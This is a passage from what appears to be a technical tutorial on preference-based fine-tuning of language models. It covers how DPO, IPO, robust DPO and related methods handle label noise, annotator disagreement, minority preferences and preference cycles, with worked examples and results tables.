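However, IPO cannot recover the missing sizes of the score differences. Its optimal policy has the same form as in standard RLHF, but the reward is the probability that a text beats a random text from the reference model. With deterministic labels and ties counted as half, those probabilities are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15 for the three continuations. At β = 1, IPO's optimal policy generates the enthusiastic text 29% of the time, compared with 74% when the log odds are the reward. The 29% would be the same if the scores were 3, 2.99 and −50.

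The paper's experiments are very small. In one, a policy chose among three options, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all probability on the top option at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference under a strong penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also warn that if an option never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. They expect this to be the more common problem in practice, because a text that appears in only one comparison often loses it. They left tests on language models to later work.

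### How much this matters in practice

In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. DPO's update on a pair shrinks as the predicted probability of the label approaches 100%. The update has a weight of 0.5 when the policy's implied reward gap is 0, and 0.007 when the gap is 5. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, moving the gap from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 5. Early stopping therefore leaves the policy at a finite distance from the reference model, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge, but that distance depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

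They add that standard RLHF may suffer less than DPO because the reward model usually underfits. Developers regularise it, so it never learns the enormous gaps in reward that would minimise its loss, and the policy is trained on the smaller gaps it learns instead.

Shared parameters also help, because one network scores every text and cannot treat each comparison separately. If the labels are noisy, similar pairs with opposite labels act like repeated comparisons of one pair, so the network no longer treats an 80% preference as certain. If the labels are deterministic, there are no such contradictions, but the network will still misjudge some near ties. Suppose it gets 2% of pairs wrong and predicts a gap of the same size for every pair. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap of log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. A more accurate network would have a larger gap, so in this case the gap reflects the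 network's limits and doesn't measure how sure annotators were.

DPO's success on film reviews supports the milder view, because the labels there were deterministic. This result is consistent with the theory, which describes where training would end, because Rafailov and colleagues measured the policies during training. But the theory does imply that β in such an experiment partly sets the speed of training, so a value that works there may not suit human labels.

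### Why random flips do not restore Bradley–Terry

Flipping some labels gives the loss a finite minimum again, but the labels still don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose text A scores higher than B, and B higher than C. If 20% of the labels are flipped, A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, or at odds of 4 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In the flipped data, A beats C only 80% of the time, because the flip rate is the same for every pair.

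A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons cannot fit all three exactly. In its best fit, A's reward is 0.97 higher than B's, and B's is 0.97 higher than C's. It predicts 73% for the neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 87% for A over C, which is too high.

The ranking is still correct, but the flip rate determines the size of the gaps. If A, B and C are the three film continuations, the true gaps are 2 and 3. At β = 1, a policy trained on the fitted gaps writes the enthusiastic text 46% of the time instead of 74%. With 10% flips, the figure would be 65%. An experimenter who changes the flip rate therefore also changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and should compare the resulting policies at equal divergence.

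### Correcting the loss for flips

If the experimenter knows the flip rate ε, the loss can take it into account. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on the recorded label, and L(l, w) for the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier heuristic, mixes the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term and rescale, which gives robust DPO (rDPO):

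rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Suppose the policy's implied reward is 1 higher for the better response in a pair than for the worse one. The DPO loss is 0.313 on the correct label and 1.313 on the flipped one. With ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.020 on the correct label and 1.647 on the flipped one. The correct label appears 80% of the time, so the average rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the DPO loss on the correct label.

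Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show, for a simplified class of policies, that the rDPO correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

To test the method on film reviews, they used much the same models and classifier as Rafailov and colleagues, with prompts of 20 tokens. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. The methods they compared with rDPO included IPO and SLiC, whose loss drops to zero once the winner leads by a set margin. These are the mean rewards of the trained policies, as scored by the same classifier:

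| Method | Labels | Reward after 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clean | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 40% flipped | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 40% flipped | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 40% flipped | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The film task is very tolerant of label noise. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary DPO still reached a mean score of 0.88. The standard deviation across its texts was 0.32, about what it would be if 88% of them scored near 1 and the rest near 0. So the noise mostly left a minority of texts negative, and few scored in between.

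PPO lost more, falling from 0.99 on clean labels to 0.78 with a reward model trained on the flipped labels. Training the reward model with the cDPO-style mixture raised this to 0.87, and the rDPO-style correction raised it to 0.94. The mixture helped PPO although it had hurt DPO, so a correction that works for one algorithm needs to be tested separately on another.

rDPO's lead probably comes partly from larger average updates. At the start of training, DPO's update on each pair has a weight of 0.5. With 40% of labels flipped, 60% of updates go the right way and 40% the wrong way, so the average update is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, a fifth of what clean labels would give. cDPO has a weight of 0.1 and an average update of 0.02, while rDPO has a weight of 2.5 and an average update of 0.5. After the same number of steps, rDPO may therefore have moved much further from the reference model, although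 optimisers that rescale their updates cancel some of this difference. The published results give rewards without KL divergences, so we can't tell which method does best at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

The theory assumes that clean labels are Bradley–Terry draws, some of which are then flipped by noise, but the clean labels in the film experiment were deterministic. Under the theory's assumption, a text with a score of 2 would beat one with a score of 1 in 64% of comparisons at a flip rate of 20%. rDPO corrects for the flips and recovers the clean loss, which has no finite minimum. That does no visible harm when the same classifier supplies the labels and grades the result, although a mean of 0.99 with almost no spread between texts could also come from one stock phrase of praise.

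Outside simulations, nobody knows the flip rate ε. On Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and got the best results with 0.1. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved on the supervised model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. This result is more relevant to real annotation than the film result, and rDPO's advantage is much smaller than it was with 40% of the labels flipped.

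### Methods that do not need the flip rate

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also flipped labels in the film task. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, DPO moved away from the reference model and gained reward more slowly over one pass through the data. This matches the weaker average push calculated above. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore the performance reached with clean labels.

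Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs whose recorded label is improbable under the current policy. A pair's weight is proportional to q^(1/β′), where q is the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the recorded label and β′ is a new setting with a default of 1. For two pairs with q of 0.90 and 0.37, the weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1 and almost exactly 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. This weighting suppresses flipped labels if the policy already ranks most pairs correctly, but it also suppresses correct labels that the policy hasn't learned yet, so a low β′ could make early mistakes permanent.

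Wu and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic's conversations, using Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the model ranks the same way the annotators did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one annotators had chosen.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
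| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The accuracy columns look as expected, but the win rates are odd. Both robust methods did better after the flips, with Dr. DPO gaining five points, and random errors shouldn't improve a dataset. The gain may come from chance, differences between training runs or some side effect of the flips on style, so Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO may not all be resistance to noise.

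Later label-flipping experiments on other data gave broadly the same ranking of methods. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety comparisons, and tested on clean labels. Every method got worse. DPO was highly sensitive to the flips, cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline, and Dr. DPO was the strongest existing method. The paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the policy's current ranking, did best at every flip rate. New methods usually do best in the papers that introduce them, so the ranking of the older methods is more trustworthy.

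All these experiments include flip rates that may be higher than ordinary error rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%. That range includes disagreement between annotators, so the rate of random mistakes should be lower.

### AlpacaFarm and the missing fall

Label noise can also change which algorithm looks best. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for training models to follow instructions, in which commercial language models replace human annotators. They also had people label 10,000 pairs of answers to check the simulation against human data.

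Their simplest simulated annotator, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as PPO ran longer or best-of-n sampling drew more answers, which is the over-optimisation curve described earlier. But the win rate did not fall when the labels came from the single GPT-4 annotator.

Because the fall did not appear under GPT-4's labels, picking the best of 1,024 answers wrongly looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO won 55% of comparisons against a fixed OpenAI model, and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

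Dubois and colleagues then created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and randomly flipped 25% of their training labels. Over-optimisation appeared. Across all the systems tested, the simulated ranking almost matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

When Dubois and colleagues tested simulated annotators, over-optimisation was strongest with 13 annotators and random label flips together, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. Noise is not necessary in general, since Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with deterministic labels from their gold model. The two results are consistent if noise makes the reward model worse and so makes over-optimisation start earlier, within the range that AlpacaFarm tested. By the formula from the rDPO analysis, 10,000 comparisons with 25% flips hold about as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

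The simulator's labels are only roughly as noisy as human labels. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators without flips, and 0.43 for the same annotators with flips. A flip rate somewhat below 25% would presumably have matched people better.

Adding noise to simulated labels helps an experimenter predict how algorithms will behave with human data, but it makes the labels worse for training a good model. A PPO model trained on the noisy labels won 43% of human comparisons, no better than the 44% won by the supervised model it started from. A PPO model trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels won 50%.

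### Errors that follow a pattern

Uniform flips are easy to program, but human errors are unlikely to be uniform. People probably make more mistakes when they are tired or in a hurry, when the texts are long, and when the two texts are nearly equal. Drawing labels from a Bradley–Terry model reproduces only the effect of near ties. The film experiment with rDPO did roughly the reverse by removing pairs with nearly equal scores and then flipping 40% of the clearer ones.

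Errors tied to a visible feature do more damage than random ones, because the reward model can learn the feature. Suppose annotators pick the better text 90% of the time when they are careful, but in 30% of comparisons they hurry and pick the longer text. Suppose also that the better text is longer in half of the pairs. Annotators then pick it 93% of the time when it is longer and 63% when it is shorter.

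A Bradley–Terry reward model can fit both figures exactly by assigning 1.56 points for being better and 1.03 points for being longer. The overall error rate is 22%. If the same 22% came from uniform flips, the model would assign 1.27 points for being better and nothing for length. More labels would make the estimate more precise in the uniform case, but in the other case they would not remove the reward for length, which is two-thirds as large as the reward for quality, and the policy would learn to write longer texts.

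*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested patterned flips like these, using a simulated flip probability that varied from pair to pair and depended partly on length. DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, lost performance fastest as flips became more common. Methods that assume one flip rate for every pair, such as cDPO and rDPO, were moderately robust. The paper's own method, FA-DPO, uses each pair's features to estimate its flip probability, and performed consistently across the conditions tested. FA-DPO needs the right features to work, and here the experimenters had created the pattern themselves. With real annotators, someone would first have to find out what the errors depend on.

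A student can see the difference between random errors and errors that favor longer text by using a sentiment classifier to compare continuations of varied length. For the first set of labels, the student flips 22% of the winners at random. For the second, the student picks the longer text in a random 30% of comparisons and follows the classifier in the rest, with 10% flips. Both sets have about the same number of errors, so if the reward model trained on the second set produces a policy with longer reviews than the first, at a similar divergence and over several runs, the extra length comes from the pattern of the errors.

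## Adding annotators who disagree

Annotators disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things. A reward model trained on their pooled labels combines their preferences by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. When the reward is a classifier, much of this combining happened earlier, when someone built the classifier's training dataset.

### Agreement between people

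Ziegler and colleagues wrote the instructions for their sentiment task, but when they picked the best of four continuations themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Agreement rates look higher when people compare pairs, because guessing alone gives 50%. If guessing is scored as 0 and perfect agreement as 100, the 60% becomes 47, the 38% becomes 17, and the 65% agreement between people who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's becomes 30.

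Noise and disagreement can produce the same figure, as with the gushing and dry reviews in the earlier example. Two people agree about 65% of the time if each picks the better summary 77% of the time, or if 77% of people always prefer one summary and 23% always prefer the other. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each, which measures how often people agree but can't distinguish between these two cases.

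### How datasets reduce opinions to one label

Each sentiment label in the IMDb data comes from one person, the reviewer. In *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) label a review negative if the reviewer rated the film 4 out of 10 or lower, and positive if the rating was 7 or higher. They leave reviews with more neutral ratings out of the labelled sets. Stanford's page for the dataset describes the remaining reviews as "highly polar".

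A review with a rating of 7 has the same label as one with a 10. The classifier's log odds therefore measure how clearly a text belongs with the positive reviews, not how many stars its author would give. The classifier also has no labelled examples of mixed reviews, where readers would probably disagree most, so its score for "found it perfectly watchable" is extrapolated from stronger opinions.

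Toxicity datasets often have several raters per comment, but developers then merge the votes. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system for sending comments to panels of moderators, uses 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five ratings on a five-point scale. A rating of 3 ("moderately toxic") or more counts as "toxic". The paper measures a model's predictions by ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.92 on the majority's label but 0.88 on individual raters' labels. Merging the votes made the task look easier without reducing the raters' disagreement.

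Suppose 40% of people find a comment toxic. A panel of five has a 32% chance of producing a "toxic" majority, so the label depends partly on who is on the panel. With 101 raters, the chance drops to about 2%. The larger panel almost always labels the comment "not toxic", so the data more often leaves out the view of the 40% who disagree.

### Separating disagreement from mistakes

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures how much this merging of labels inflates a classifier's measured performance. It defines a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times. It estimates how often recorded labels differ from primary labels by using questions that annotators answered more than once, or a statistical approximation where a dataset has no repeats. It then removes the estimated errors and compares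 the classifier's decision with each annotator's primary label.

In a simplified model, annotators misreport their own view 10% of the time. If a share s of them truly finds a comment toxic, the recorded share is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). A recorded share of 10% then implies s = 0, so mistakes explain all the dissent, while a recorded share of 40% implies s = 37.5%, so mistakes raise the share by only 2.5 percentage points.

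Jigsaw reports a ROC AUC of 0.95 for models on its toxicity task. Gordon and colleagues found that even a classifier that predicted every merged label perfectly would reach only 0.73 against people's primary labels. This limit applies to any classifier that gives everyone the same answer, so a better network can't remove it. On object recognition, where people mostly agree, their correction for disagreement changed little.

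High overall agreement can hide this problem when most texts are harmless. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets that reported 92% agreement, a figure raised by the easy, harmless tweets. In that study, 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of coders, but only 1.3% by all of them.

Some disagreement depends on the rater's background. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier findings that definitions of hate speech vary by country, and that feminist activists, antiracism activists and amateurs label the same kind of material differently. In one toxicity task, women agreed with each other less than men did. In another study, giving annotators a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement. *Venire* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Its model for predicting disagreement reached a ROC AUC of 0.74 when it took account of the raters and 0.69 when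 it did not. What a toxicity reward penalises therefore depends partly on who the raters were, in addition to the dialect bias described earlier.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people always prefer output A and 40% always prefer B. With enough labels, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the formula for the best policy gives

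odds of A over B = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

| β | Odds of A over B | Share of outputs that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the policy happens to match the split of preferences in the population. At β = 0.1, although only a modest majority prefers A, people who prefer B get it less than 2% of the time. The same is true of DPO.

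If everyone slightly preferred A and the 40% of votes for B were mistakes, the result at β = 0.1 would be exactly what people wanted. The correction for random label flips assumes this, which is risky because, with a flip rate of 40%, robust DPO would treat every vote for B as an error and drive B's probability to zero.

Merging votes before training also exaggerates the majority's preference. If each label is the majority vote of five people, A wins 68% of comparisons instead of 60%, and at β = 0.1 the odds in favor of A rise from 58 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1. A deterministic label from a classifier is the extreme case, in which B never wins.

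### Two groups in the film-review task

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, added two simulated groups of annotators with different preferences to the IMDb exercise. The majority group supplied 80% of the preference data and wanted positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier. The minority group supplied the other 20% and wanted short reviews. When they trained GPT-2 with a single reward model for both groups, its reviews became very positive but stayed longer than the minority wanted.

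Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward model fitted to pooled data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. But averaging alone need not erase the preference for brevity. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the more positive text, 20% prefer the shorter one, and each group follows its own criterion 90% of the time. A text that is both more positive and shorter wins 90% of comparisons, and a text that is more positive but longer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A Bradley–Terry model based only on these two criteria fits both figures by giving the more positive text 1.62 points and the shorter text 0.58. The wordy reviews may have had another cause as well, such as longer texts containing more praise.

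Their alternative gives each group its own reward model and maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise over π: min over groups u of (average of r_u) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

If the annotators' groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps. PPO then updates the policy for the group with the lowest current reward. In the film task, this produced reviews that were both positive and short.

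In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. As the ratio of the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing, while its accuracy on the majority's rose from 67% to 72%. They report that total accuracy fell from 69% to 57%, but that figure counts both groups equally. Weighted by group size, it stays at 69%, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the decline for the minority.

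With a language model of 7 billion parameters, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate on the minority's criteria was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of a single reward trained on the 10:1 data, for each of three pairs of tastes. However, the MaxMin reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, and much of the benefit may have come from that balance. The lead over a single reward trained on a 1:1 mix was 8, 2 and 3 points, and the two smaller leads could easily be chance because the test used only 50 prompts.

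### When the minority is small

When each group has its own reward model, a smaller group's model has less training data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review setting and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority came close to parity only once its share reached roughly 20%, as in the original experiment.

Their own method adds a layer that all groups share, followed by a separate output for each group. The shared layer learns from everyone's comparisons, and only the last step relies on the group's own data. To test it, they changed the groups' preferences so that the majority wanted brevity and the minority's score was 70% sentiment and 30% brevity. The table shows the minority's average scores, and its last two columns show how often each policy's text beat text from a policy trained with the true scores.

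| Minority's share of the data | Score, MaxMin | Score, SharedRep | Wins, MaxMin | Wins, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24% | 31% |

The policy with the true scores reached 0.808. With a 1% minority, SharedRep closed 44% of the gap between MaxMin and that level.

The task suits the method because both groups want brevity, so some of what the minority wants can be learned from the majority's data. On school maths problems, where the groups shared a weaker interest in correct answers, SharedRep was far ahead with minorities of up to 10% but behind at 15% and 20%. Sharing seems to help most when the minority's own data are scarce. The table gives no scores for the majority, so it doesn't show whether the minority's gains made results worse for the majority.

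### Matching the spread of opinion

Film ratings can also be used to train a model to reproduce the range of opinion instead of finding one text for everyone. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used Amazon reviews of 692 films with ratings from 1 to 5, including the middle ratings that IMDb's labelled sets omit. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model write a rating and then a matching review.

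One part of the loss moves the model's probabilities for the ratings towards their frequencies among real reviewers. The other part is the DPO loss conditioned on the rating. In each pair, the preferred text is a real review with that rating, and the rejected text is a review of the same film with a different rating. A hostile review can therefore be preferred when the rating is 1 and rejected when it is 5, and the two comparisons no longer conflict.

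With both GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, GDPO came closer to the real spread of ratings than supervised fine-tuning or ordinary DPO, and its reviews matched their ratings better. In a second task from Yao and colleagues, the model was meant to express opinions on world affairs in the proportions found in a national survey. For Pythia-2.8B and the United States, the distance from the survey's distribution (zero is a perfect match) was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. DPO moved the model away from a distribution it had already learned fairly well. During DPO training, the reward gap in favour of the least common opinions stayed negative and kept falling.

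A policy that reproduces the spread of opinions can satisfy fewer people than one that always writes the most popular output. In the 60/40 example, a policy that writes A 60% of the time gives a random person their preferred output in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for a policy that always writes A. GDPO therefore makes more sense for simulating an audience or showing a range of reviews than for answering one reader.

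### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a Bradley–Terry reward model combines conflicting preferences. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, it ranks texts as the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, would, by each text's average probability of being preferred to the others.

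Under this rule, a text that most people prefer to every alternative can lose. Suppose 60% of people rank three texts A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, so its count is 0.7. The fitted reward is 0.31 higher for B than for A, and at β = 0.1 the best policy writes B about 21 times as often as A, given equal starting odds. Without C in the data, it would write A 58 times as often as B. Whether the policy favours the majority's first choice can therefore depend on which other texts the reference model happens to produce.

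Annotators also have a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it and +10 to each of the others, its average effect is +1.2. But the reward model learns a gap of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so training removes the information.

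Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The Bradley–Terry model recovers this ranking when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every text. Disagreement is mostly harmless in that case, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because a few people care far more about one text than anyone does about the other.

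Numerical ratings would avoid this limit in principle, because ordinary regression on them converges to the average, but they would bring back inconsistent scoring.

Distributional preference learning (DPL) still trains on comparisons but makes disagreement visible. Its reward model estimates a distribution of scores for each text, for example with a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. The statistic r² is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts' means. A low r² suggests that something outside the text affected the labels. On Anthropic's conversations, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined.

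The extra information can change which answer scores higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of DPL did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but only 13% of the time when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their estimated range. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the bottom of the range penalises answers that would be strongly rejected by some annotators or under some instructions.

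DPL doesn't separate disagreement from noise, because inconsistent answers from one person widen the range of scores it predicts just as conflicting answers from two people do. It can still help identify texts worth reviewing.

### What two synthetic groups leave out

The conflict in the first film-review experiment is mild. The group that wants positive reviews is indifferent to length, and the group that wants short ones is indifferent to sentiment, so a short positive review such as "loved it" pleases both. In SharedRep-RLHF, both groups want brevity. These experiments test whether training finds a compromise when one exists, but they provide little evidence about cases where one group's favourite is another's last choice.

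Real groups are also harder to find. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that each annotator's group is known, while Chakraborty and colleagues infer membership but set the number of groups to two. Someone who sides with the majority on film reviews may be in the minority on jokes about religion, so a single group label would not describe both preferences.

Both film simulations also use the classifier to determine what counts as positive. Their annotators differ in how much they value sentiment, but never disagree about whether a sarcastic review is positive. Adding groups with different weights doesn't restore this second kind of disagreement, which Gordon and colleagues measured for toxicity.

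A student can create a sharper conflict with the same classifier by having 60% of simulated annotators choose the text with the higher score and 40% choose the text with the lower one. The student can then train at β = 1 and β = 0.1 and report the results for each group separately. With only the average score, readers would see the majority's gain but miss the minority's loss.

### The case for averaging

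Sometimes one decision has to apply to everyone. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a commenting platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. In the 60/40 example, always choosing A satisfies more people than any other policy, and it also gives the highest average benefit if the two groups care equally.

Helping the worst-off group can greatly lower the average score across everyone. Suppose one group prefers output A and the other prefers B, and each gets 1 point for its preferred output and 0 for the other. The policy that maximises the lower of the two groups' averages writes A and B equally often, whether the groups are 60% and 40% of the population or 99% and 1%. In the second case the average score across everyone is 0.5, when always writing the majority's preferred output would give 0.99. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme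 preferences could be dangerous. The same rule would help a small group that enjoys abusive text and a small group that needs information about grants.

The MaxMin rule also depends on which group is worst off, and preference comparisons can't determine that. The zero point of each group's reward is arbitrary, and moving it can change which group has the lowest reward. Someone has to put the groups on a common scale, and choosing that scale is as much a value judgement as choosing majority rule. A simulation avoids this problem only because the experimenter defines both scores.

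Averaging is easiest to defend when the groups' stakes are similar and the same people don't lose every time. In the Pell Grant example, the stakes differ. For such cases, *Jury Learning* (2022) offers a more open alternative, in which annotators are modeled individually and the developer states whose views should decide a contested label. The developer of a film-review generator may not need to choose between annotators, since the generator can let each reader pick a gushing review or a dry one.

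## Adding preferences that run in a cycle

In the 60/40 example, most people prefer the same text, so a reward model can at least learn the majority's view. With three groups and three texts, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, so no ranking of the texts matches all three majority preferences.

### Why a single score cannot produce a cycle

The proof takes two lines. Let r be any score that gives each text one number:

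If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C).

A cycle also needs r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Deterministic labels always mark the response with the better classifier score as preferred, so the dataset contains no cycles unless the program breaks exact ties at random.

Sampling labels from the Bradley–Terry model adds errors, but the proof still holds for the underlying probabilities. A beats B more than half the time exactly when r(A) > r(B), because the logistic function exceeds 50% only when its input is positive. Individual labels can still form a cycle by chance. With one draw per pair, this happens about 1% of the time for the earlier film continuations with log odds of 3, 1 and −2, and 25% of the time for three texts with equal scores. Collecting more labels per pair removes these cycles unless the scores are equal, in which case each text's share of wins gets close to 50%.

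Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If the majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, some score ranks the texts in the same order. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three texts is enough to rule out cycles.

Comparing policies by win rate can produce a cycle even when the texts themselves can't form one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which policy P produces outputs worth 2, 4 and 9 equally often, Q produces 1, 6 and 8, and R produces 3, 5 and 7. If the higher number always wins, P beats Q in five of the nine pairings, Q beats R in five, and R beats P in five. All three average 5. With a classifier as the true reward, average scores therefore rank policies consistently, but win rates may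 not.

### A cycle from three scores

To build a cycle between texts, an experimenter can score each text on several qualities and simulate annotators who weigh them differently. Here are three ways to continue "I saw this film on Sunday and":

- A: "loved every single minute of it from start to finish"
- B: "damn, it was good"
- C: "would respectfully call it fairly pleasant"

In this invented table, each quality has a score from 1 to 3. A sentiment classifier and a politeness classifier could supply two of the scores, and a word count could supply the third. Each annotator puts 80% of the weight on a favourite quality and 10% on each of the other two.

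| Text | Sentiment | Brevity | Politeness | Total for the sentiment fan | Total for the brevity fan | Total for the politeness fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The sentiment fan ranks the texts A > B > C, the brevity fan ranks them B > C > A, and the politeness fan ranks them C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but in majority votes between pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

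A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the texts equal rewards. Each text wins 67% of the time against one rival and 33% against the other, an average of 50%, so all three have the same Borda count. The model predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.693, the same as guessing. A model that could predict 67% for the usual winner of each pair would reach 0.637. With equal rewards, the best-policy formula multiplies every text's probability by the same factor, so the policy stays at the reference model for any β.

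In the training logs, this looks like a reward model with too little data, but more comparisons would not help with a pure cycle.

The outcome changes if one of the pairs is missing from the data. Without any comparisons of C with A, the model scores A above B by log 2, or 0.69, and B above C by the same amount. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually wins 33% of the time. If the reference model produces all three equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces A 99.9% of the time. Leaving out A against B would make B the favourite instead, and leaving out B against C would make it C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar three-annotator example to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

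### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

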